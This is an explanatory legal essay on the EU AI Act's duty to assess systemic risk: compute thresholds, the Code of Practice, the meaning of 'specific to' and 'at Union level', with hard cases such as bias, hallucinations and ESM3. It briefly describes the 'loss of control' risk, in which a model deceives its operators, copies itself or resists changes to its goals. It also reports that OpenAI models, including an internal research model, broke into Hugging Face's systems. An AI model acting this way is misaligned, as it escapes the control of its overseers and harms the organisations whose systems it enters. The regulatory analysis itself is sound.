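# Assessing and mitigating systemic risk at Union level under the EU AI Act

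## The legal duty and the terms it uses

Article 55(1)(b) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the models on which many of these products run, and Article 55 applies only to the most capable of those models.

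A company with such a model must work out how the model could cause widespread harm in the EU, identify the sources of that harm, and reduce the risk. The full wording, available with the Act's definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks from a model's development, release and use. It includes "possible" risks, so a company cannot wait for a first accident before it starts looking. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the EU's market or society.

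The provider, meaning the company responsible for the model, assesses systemic risk "at Union level", and the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the assessment. No EU authority carries out a Union-wide assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Even with such checks, each provider assesses its own model, and accurate separate assessments may not add up to an accurate picture of all the models on the EU market together.

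Article 55 also contains three related duties. Providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

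### Models, providers and the market

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rule of thumb. As CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication) and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The consultation draft had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the final threshold excludes many smaller models that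 the draft would have covered.

The line between a model and a system is less firm than the Act's structure suggests. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found few definitions of "AI model", and those were often derived from definitions of "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. Under that definition, a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers would be part of the system, even though it may determine whether a dangerous answer reaches anyone. A provider that assessed only the model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

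A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers based inside or outside the Union. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but only if the change is substantial. Under the Commission's test, described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must take more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original's training computation and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose,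 uses far less. Hundreds of firms could thus adapt the same model without any of them owing an assessment under Article 55, leaving the original provider to foresee any risk their adaptations create together.

Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time. This definition is easy to apply to a model that customers can buy or download, but harder to apply to one that its developer uses only in-house. The question gained practical importance in July 2026, when models from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, and argues that companies cannot assume that such models escape the Act. Recital 97 of the Act exempts models in purely internal use if the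 use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always come under the relevant obligations. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding by themselves, so the question remains unsettled.

The value chain is the sequence of firms and products through which a model reaches its final users. For example, a provider might sell access to a software company, which builds an assistant that a hospital buys. Article 3 does not define "value chain", though the definition of systemic risk depends on the term.

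### What counts as a risk

The Act's concept of systemic risk builds on its general concept of risk, which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Both are necessary, so a catastrophe that cannot happen is not a risk in this sense.

The Act gives no formula for combining the probability of harm with its severity. The usual method is to multiply them, but this can give equal weight to very different risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of harming ten million people and a one-in-ten chance of harming 100,000 both give an expected 10,000 people harmed. A regulator might reasonably treat the first as much worse, because a society may be unable to recover from the larger loss, and Article 3(2) does not rule out that judgement. It also leaves open how to estimate the probability of a harm that has never occurred, as is often the case with the most advanced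 models.

### How a model comes under Article 55

A general-purpose AI model falls under Article 55 if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* quotes a definition under which a model has such capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its kind. Whether a model meets this definition cannot be observed directly, so under Article 51 it is presumed to do so if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total.

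Engineers usually estimate training compute for a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six reflects about two operations per parameter and token to compute an output, and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ and stays just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. A provider can do this sum before training starts, which is much of the appeal of compute as a criterion.

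According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, and must supply its estimate and the method behind it. The law firm Freshfields points out that the notification may therefore be due before training is complete. The provider may contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but the obligations still apply while the Commission considers the case.

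The Commission can also designate models that the presumption misses. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, and it applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and results on capability tests. The criteria also cover reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Users are counted separately for each model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months later if the first request fails.

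The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended dozens of the Act's provisions but left Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. The European Commission's questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, still give 10²⁵ as the threshold. The Commission can revise it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without going through the full legislative process. It issued its guidelines in July 2025 and added answers to frequent questions in 2026, apparently without reissuing the guidelines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says companies still find the distinctions about capability and modification hard to apply.

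The bar for high-impact capabilities rises with the best models of the day, but the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models raised this problem in July 2025, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the rules on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under them, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than compute, or make clear that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The threshold can also miss capable models, since a developer can obtain strong capabilities with less training compute, for instance by training a small model on the outputs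 of a large one. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, coordinated six expert reports on better ways to recognise general-purpose models and those with systemic risk, but compute remains the only automatic trigger so far.

### The Code and its signatories

The Act imposes the duty but does not set out a method for carrying it out. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides much of that method. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and the member states. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers with duties under Article 55 and covers the steps from identifying risks to deciding whether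 they are acceptable.

Signing is voluntary, and the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. Its legal weight comes from Article 55(2), which allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Unlike the Code, it brings a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows it is presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duty, unless someone shows otherwise. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus refers to the "limited legal effect" of such codes. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, leaving it to assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result.

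The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have found the Code adequate. In its public guidance, the Commission describes the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, qualifies this comparison by pointing out that the Code gives no presumption of conformity. It also records that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so the Code is likely to be the main yardstick for some years. A provider that does not adhere to the Code has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

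Signatories mostly gain an easier relationship with the regulator. The Commission has promised to focus on whether they keep to the Code, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and was still absent from the list, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Signing does not show that a company has a model with systemic risk, since the Safety and Security chapter may never apply to many of the smaller signatories.

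### When the duties apply

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose AI models, because Article 101, which gives it that power, took effect later. During that year, the Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus postponed a large part of the Act to December 2027 and August 2028, but the delay applies to high-risk AI systems and not to the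 model rules.

A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This later deadline applies even to the three models that the chairs of the safety chapter named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced on the EU market: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

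## What makes a risk systemic

A provider whose model falls under Article 55 has to work out which of the model's risks the duty covers. A frontier model might insult a customer, help a student cheat or help someone plan an attack on a power grid, and only some of these are systemic risks. Under Article 3(65), as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

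### The elements of the definition

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to what the most advanced models can do. A fire in a provider's data centre could stop thousands of European businesses from working for a day. The disruption would be large and would spread down the value chain, but it would probably fall outside the definition because it would not depend on how capable the model was.

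A model can have a significant impact on the Union market either through its reach or through the harm it does, or could foreseeably do, to public health or security, to safety, to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. A model with few customers can therefore still create a systemic risk, as Palumbo points out in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026). The harm also need not have occurred yet. Scholars disagree about how far "Union market" extends beyond commerce. In practice, though, the market-impact requirement adds little when the Commission classifies models, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats training compute above 10²⁵ operations as a sign that a model could have such an impact. The same threshold is thus a proxy for both a model's capabilities and their effect on the market.

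The last element concerns how harm spreads. A security flaw in a model may pass to the products built on it and to the firms that buy them. Article 3(65) leaves unclear whether the risk or its impact has to spread. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chose the impact. That fits a security flaw but not a biological attack, because a pathogen spreads between people rather than between software products. In that case, the model's ability to help an attacker is what passes down the value chain. Yet the Code lists biological attacks as a systemic risk, so its drafters must have understood propagation fairly loosely.

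A risk has to meet all these requirements. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, infer from this that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, so a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept that a highly capable model may, exceptionally, pose no systemic risk, but not because of its guardrails. Guardrails count towards the mitigation that Article 55 requires and do not take the model out of its scope. The Commission's position is more convincing, because users can remove the guardrails from some models, and a provider whose guardrails released it from Article 55 would no longer have to show the AI Office that they still worked.

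### Risks from a system and risks to a system

Palumbo finds two possible meanings in the word "systemic", which the three elements do not explain. A risk may be systemic because it comes from a system, such as a model that runs inside thousands of products. It may also be systemic because it threatens a system that society depends on, such as the courts, elections or the flow of public information.

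Suppose a model helps fraudsters forge payslips. Each deceived lender loses money, and an assessor can add up the losses. But if forgeries become so common that lenders stop trusting payslips, honest applicants cannot get loans either, including people no fraudster targeted. An assessor who counts only the victims of fraud will miss this wider harm.

Palumbo argues that the Act covers both kinds of risk, and gives two reasons for including risks to social systems. First, the recitals describe large-scale harm to systems that society needs to function. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page supports the first reason, since it includes the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Second, anyone who assesses an ordinary risk already has to consider how it spreads through the product, so legislators would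 not have needed a separate term if only a risk's origin mattered.

The argument from redundancy depends on careful drafting, which the Act's history gives some reason to doubt. Carey (2025) recounts in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" entered the Act late, after the release of ChatGPT had upset negotiations over a text written for specialised products. Legislators in a hurry may have wanted little more than a term for very large risks. The recital is therefore stronger support than the argument from redundancy, even though it is not binding.

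The choice matters most for fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. A provider that considers only risks from its model will ask how many people might suffer a breach of privacy or unequal treatment, much as companies do under data protection law. If it also considers risks to social systems, it has to ask whether, for example, the model could change public debate so much that people can no longer effectively exercise their freedom of expression.

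There is no agreed method for answering such a question. Palumbo notes that in the study of dynamical systems, a system is a set of connected components that work as a unit, in which one failure can set off others. In finance, where systemic risk means the risk of a breakdown of the financial system, the components are banks and markets. Nobody has a comparable theory of society as a whole. Palumbo suggests that the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights can help identify what deserves protection, but they do not describe how a model would damage it.

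### What "specific to" means

Which risks a provider must assess depends more on the word "specific" than on any other word in Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read that word.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. This could mean that a whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Hardly any risk would then qualify. Cyberattacks and disinformation would not, because older models can already assist with both.

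It could instead mean that the level of a particular risk must be significantly higher in more advanced models than in less advanced ones. This comparative reading can be written as

ΔR = (p₁ × s₁) − (p₀ × s₀)

where p is the probability of harm, s its severity, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the more and the less advanced model. Suppose an older model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a cyberattack that harms a million people, and a new model raises it to one in a hundred. Expected harm rises from 1,000 people to 10,000, and the risk is specific to the new model's capabilities. Now suppose both models create a one-in-ten chance of a wave of fraud that also harms a million people. Expected harm is 100,000 either way. The fraud is ten times worse than the cyberattack, but it does not count as systemic because the better model adds nothing to it.

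On the broadest reading, a risk need only be specific to capabilities that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if other models have them too. Hallucinations and large-scale discrimination could then easily qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the comparative reading prevails. Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of probability and severity, which are matters of degree, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach. Article 51 counts against the generous reading because it links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, neither of which would be needed to establish that a model can write text. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can contest its classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which also supports the comparative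 reading. The Code, too, lists particular capabilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks or weapons.

The argument from Article 51 is the strongest because Article 51 is part of the law, while the Code is voluntary and the guidelines acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recital 110 supports both sides, because its examples include harmful bias and the spread of false content. Under the comparative reading, a provider would have to assess those risks only where greater capability makes them worse.

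Hacker and colleagues do not specify a baseline for the comparison, though the choice greatly affects the result. The less advanced model could be last year's flagship or a small model that anyone can download. A provider that compares each model only with its predecessor might find a modest increase every time and never call it significant, even though a risk that grows by a fifth with each release is more than six times as large after ten releases.

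### How the Code narrows the field

The Code turns the definition into a procedure that starts from five types of risk, one for each interest in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The types overlap, and the examples under them include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, environmental harm, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent.

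Samwald and colleagues then distinguish essential from contributing characteristics. The essential ones are the three elements of Article 3(65). The six contributing characteristics help a provider to judge the nature of a risk:

- it increases with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier;
- it increases with the model's reach;
- it can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond;
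- it can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- its effects are permanent or very hard to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The first item fits poorly with the comparative reading. If "specific" means that greater capability makes the risk significantly worse, an increase with capability is nearly an essential characteristic, but the Code treats it as only a contributing one. The drafters may have wanted to leave the meaning of "specific" open. The other items resemble the features of systemic risk that Hacker and colleagues draw from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: large scale, harm to a group that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and connections through which failures spread.

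Four specified systemic risks emerge from this scheme, and signatories must always assess them.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the risk that an AI model helps bring about attacks or accidents of these kinds. This includes making such weapons significantly easier for malicious actors to develop or obtain, or significantly increasing the harm they could do.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This may happen, for example, because a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

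Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could contribute by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them or running many attacks at once.

Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The term covers only manipulation aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

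The wording of these entries mostly fits the comparative reading. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks refer to significantly lower barriers or significantly greater impact, and the entry on manipulation refers to significantly enhanced capabilities. All three imply a comparison with what people could do before. Loss of control is different, because a model too weak to act on its own could hardly escape human control. It comes closest to being a category of risk specific to advanced models.

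According to a summary of the chapter by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They list possible risks from the five types, taking into account past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic. A provider must therefore consider discrimination, for example, but may drop it after concluding that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It cannot drop cyber offence this way, because cyber offence is one of the four.

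### Four hard cases

Large-scale discrimination easily meets two of the three requirements. If employers across the EU screen applicants with products built on the same biased model, the bias spreads down the value chain, and good candidates lose jobs they should have had. The third requirement, specificity, is harder to establish because the research reviewed by Hacker and colleagues is inconclusive on whether more advanced models are more biased. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias, which shows in the associations a model makes, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that discrimination qualifies, mainly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more.

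That argument relies heavily on reach. Under Article 3(65), reach is a way for a risk to affect the market, but the risk must still be linked to advanced capabilities. A cheap, older model could discriminate on the same scale if it were built into every recruitment product. Greater trust is a better argument, since people may trust a model precisely because it is capable. The evidence on implicit bias may also be a better argument, if it holds for current models.

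Hallucinations, the false or misleading statements that models present as fact, pose the opposite problem because they tend to become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite one comparison in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 40% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%. Both models are long out of date, but the direction of change matters because a risk that falls as capability rises cannot be specific to the most capable models.

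They see one way around this, because a better model may make its remaining errors more convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that users act on half of the older model's false statements and three quarters of the newer model's. With the error rates above, the older model would mislead its users in 20% of cases (0.40 × 0.50) and the newer one in about 22% (0.29 × 0.75). A provider would have to measure the real shares for each product. Even then, Hacker and colleagues would call hallucinations systemic only if they damaged public information on a large scale. Scattered errors would not be enough, even if they seriously harmed someone, as when ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. Hacker and colleagues also read the Code as recognising hallucinations as a potential systemic risk, but the Code lists them as a tendency of models that may be a source of risk.

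Energy use seems a stronger candidate for a systemic risk, but its link to capabilities is also weak. Larger models generally need more computation, and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, use more electricity for each answer. Hacker and colleagues therefore regard climate and environmental damage as a systemic risk, with economic effects throughout the EU. However, electricity consumption depends on how a developer obtains a capability and how often people use it. A new design that achieved the same results with a tenth of the power would remove most of the damage without changing the capabilities. The Code includes the environment among its examples, so signatories have to consider it. Recital 110 does not mention it, although its list is open-ended.

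The risk from ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, fits the definition, but the models themselves may not. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger versions only through an online service with safety filters.

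*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares ESM3's capabilities with a seven-step chain from the intention to attack to the release of a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues judged that the model could make four of the steps easier. Small improvements at several steps can together greatly increase the chance of success. If an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of seven independent steps, the whole plan has a 0.8% chance of success (0.5⁷). Raising the chance to 70% at four of the steps increases this to 3% (0.7⁴ × 0.5³), almost four times as high. These probabilities are only illustrative, and Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on judgement, not experiment. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world danger.

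ESM3 faces an earlier legal obstacle, because Article 3(65) covers only risks from general-purpose AI models. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, such a model should be able to generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. ESM3 could still arguably qualify, because Recital 98 associates generality with models that have at least a billion parameters, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a kind of input or output. The Commission's guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions, but their examples of models outside the definition include one trained to model physical systems, even with ample computing power. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

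Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could accept that a model capable of a wide range of tasks within biology is general enough, and then designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk even though its training compute is below 10²⁵ operations. It could also remove or loosen the language criterion in its guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act to allow the designation of models that are not general-purpose, or rely on other laws, such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Qureshi and colleagues favour designation together with new guidelines, which would be quicker than an amendment but would stretch "general-purpose" to cover a model that cannot answer a question in words.

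### Too narrow or too vague?

Critics of the Code have objected most often to its treatment of fundamental rights. The third draft, in March 2025, moved many risks to a list that providers could choose to consider. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* traces how this second category went from "additional" to "optional", and reports that a participant in a drafting workshop defended lighter requirements as a way to keep Europe from missing out on innovation. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), argued that the change rested on a narrow interpretation of the Act, whose definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights. A joint letter that CDT (2025) published with other civil society groups warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had selected, and that the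 provider could withhold information about the rest from companies building on its model.

The final Code partly addresses this criticism by requiring signatories to draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when they compile their lists. But the four risks that every signatory must assess do not include fundamental rights, apart from a mention under harmful manipulation. The joint letter's concern about outside assessors therefore still partly applies when a provider decides that a risk to rights is not systemic.

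Defenders of a short list can reply that providers can test for the risks on it. For example, an evaluator can give a model software with a known vulnerability and record whether the model finds it. An injury to human dignity is much harder to quantify, but that does not make it less serious. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think that quantification is compatible with protecting rights, provided that the assessment begins with the severity of the harm and weighs competing interests. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose methods that make their risks look small. They are writing mainly about specialised high-risk systems, but providers assessing systemic risk have the same incentive. A fixed list gives providers less room for such choices, though only for the risks on it.

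Hacker and colleagues also object that the frontier moves. As better models appear, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced and so lose its systemic-risk status, even though just as many people use it and it is no safer. The fixed compute threshold reduces this problem for whole models, but the comparative reading reintroduces it for individual risks. Once every new model can find software vulnerabilities equally well, none of them adds much to the risk that the others already pose.

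Hacker and colleagues would separate two questions that the Act runs together, which are whether a model can create a systemic risk and whether Article 55 should apply to it. In their view, any model could create such a risk, but legislators could still limit Article 55 to certain models, for example to spare small companies or to keep the rule clear. That limit would be a policy choice and would imply nothing about the safety of other models. They point out that image models well behind the frontier have produced fake nude pictures of real people on a large scale. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter take the opposite view of the current text. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they call specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition.

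Carey makes a more basic criticism, that the Act leaves uncertainty in place instead of resolving it. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the best so far, so the term has no content of its own. The thresholds also reflect the performance of earlier models. The Act largely lets providers decide what counts as a systemic risk, and Carey expects them to favour risks they can model technically. He compares the problem to EU fishing rules that set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the rules because taking the large fish left a poorer breeding stock. A law based on an early scientific judgement may be hard to correct when the science changes.

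The final Code answers some of the criticism Carey made of its drafts. A provider can calculate training compute in advance, so it usually knows whether it will have duties under Article 55, and it knows four of the risks it must assess. His argument remains strong for everything else. Palumbo observes that the phrase "society as a whole" makes a seemingly closed definition open-ended in practice, and the Code leaves providers to decide how far the definition extends. Because the definition is open-ended, a new danger can come under Article 55 without an amendment to the Act, an advantage the fishing rules lacked. The chairs also asked for regular reviews of the safety chapter, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, so that the list of specified risks could change too.

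A regular review would not by itself address harms that no single model causes. Hacker and colleagues describe failures across several models that share training data or design, for instance when financial firms use similar models and all sell at once in a crisis. Each model might be ordinary and harmless on its own. Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities of "models", in the plural, which leaves some room for such a risk. Under the Code, however, each signatory is expected to identify the risks "stemming from the model". The Code mentions interactions with other models as a possible source, but a provider can examine those only as far as it knows what models its competitors have built and who uses them.

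## What "at Union level" adds

Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", so an assessment that is accurate for one hospital, or even for all of Portugal, may still be too narrow. The Act does not define the phrase, so readers must infer its meaning from the provisions that use it.

### Where the Act uses the phrase

The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) attaches "at Union level" to risk in six articles.

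| Provision | Who acts | What the phrase does |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(b) | Each provider | Sets the scale at which the provider assesses and mitigates "possible" systemic risks |
| Article 56(2)(c) and (d) | AI Office and AI Board | Sets the same scale for codes of practice |
| Article 68(3)(a)(i) | Scientific panel | Describes the "possible" systemic risks that the panel watches for |
| Article 90(1)(a) | Scientific panel | Limits formal alerts about a model's dangers to a "concrete identifiable risk" of this scale |
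| Article 92(1)(b) | AI Office | Gives a ground for evaluating a model |
| Article 93(1)(b) and (3) | Commission | Limits demands for mitigation, and binding commitments by providers, to risks of this scale |

In these provisions, "at Union level" describes the size of a risk. Elsewhere in the Act it describes who acts, as in the heading "Governance at Union level" above the rules on the AI Office and the Board. In Article 55 the phrase could conceivably describe who acts, but that article places the duty on providers. In Articles 90 and 93 it can only refer to the risk.

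The evidence required also differs. A provider must consider risks that are only possible, whereas the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern", based on an evaluation, before it can request mitigation under Article 93(1)(b), so the provider's duty begins well before the Commission can use that power. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 90* page omits the word "systemic" and covers any general-purpose AI model, and the wording on its *Recital 163* page is nearly the same. The panel could arguably raise an alert about a model too small for Article 55, although the title of Article 90 still refers to systemic risks.

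Recitals 110 and 111 explain systemic risk at length without using the phrase "at Union level". Recital 110 describes kinds of damage. Recital 111, as given on the European Commission's page, concerns classification and refers to a model's "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Neither gives a minimum number of people or countries affected.

Although a systemic risk by definition has a significant impact on the Union market, the phrase "at Union level" directs the assessment to effects in the EU, so a provider cannot simply reuse a study of American users. It also requires the provider to add up effects across borders. Suppose a model enables a type of fraud that costs each of the 27 member states €40 million a year. National authorities might not treat that as a priority, but the EU as a whole would lose €1.08 billion a year.

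### What counts as the Union market

Which effects the provider has to add up depends on what "Union market" means in the definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow reading that covers only economic and commercial effects, and a broad one that also covers damage to the rights and laws the market depends on.

The narrow reading draws on the Act's legal basis and its roots in product safety law. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and the Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which permits common rules for the internal market. The definition's wording also gives this reading some support, because it treats harm to health, rights or society as a cause of an impact on the market. A provider could argue that harm alone is not enough and that someone must also show an impact on the market.

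Hacker and colleagues prefer the broad reading. Drawing on scholarship that goes back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, they argue that the Union market is a legal construction and that fundamental rights are therefore part of it. The Act's aims support their reading. Article 1 lists the protection of health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy alongside the internal market, and the Act's high-risk uses include largely non-commercial areas such as policing and migration.

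The Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes very large online platforms assess systemic risks, refers to such risks "in the Union" and does not require them to affect the market. Palumbo thinks the difference in wording may not matter, because both laws rest on Article 114 and large social harms affect the internal market at least indirectly. Hacker and colleagues argue from the shared legal basis that the AI Act never needed to require a market impact. They want the Commission to clarify that the impact need not be purely economic, and they want legislators to eventually delete the requirement.

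Article 114 is therefore a weak argument for the narrow reading, since the same article supports a law without any market test. The wording of the definition is a better argument, but most large harms would meet the definition anyway. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased recruitment software keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best and that biased credit scoring restricts access to capital, both of which are economic effects.

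The choice of reading would still change what a provider measures. On the narrow reading, discrimination against a small, poor minority would count for little, because the lost output would be small. A manipulated referendum might not count at all if nobody could estimate its economic cost. The broad reading fits the Code better, because the Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess harmful manipulation without first showing a loss of trade.

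### Harm in one member state, or from outside the EU

A nationwide blackout in Malta would affect about half a million people, fewer than live in many European cities. Whether a model that could cause one poses a risk at Union level depends on whether harm must cross a border to count.

Article 3(61) of the Act defines a "widespread infringement" partly by the number of member states involved. The breach must harm people in at least two member states besides the one where it originated or where the responsible company is based, or the same operator must commit it in at least three member states at once. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) sets no such minimum. Recital 110, as the European Commission reproduces it, also mentions a chain reaction that affects a single city. Palumbo, however, describes systemic risks under both the AI Act and the DSA as "EU-wide".

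These positions are compatible if one distinguishes where a harm occurs from where it could occur. A model on sale throughout the EU that could help someone attack Malta's power grid could probably help someone attack other grids, so the risk would exist at Union level even if the first blackout were local. A flaw that affected only a model's answers in Maltese would seldom qualify as a Union-level risk unless the damage could spread, for instance through banks that also operate elsewhere.

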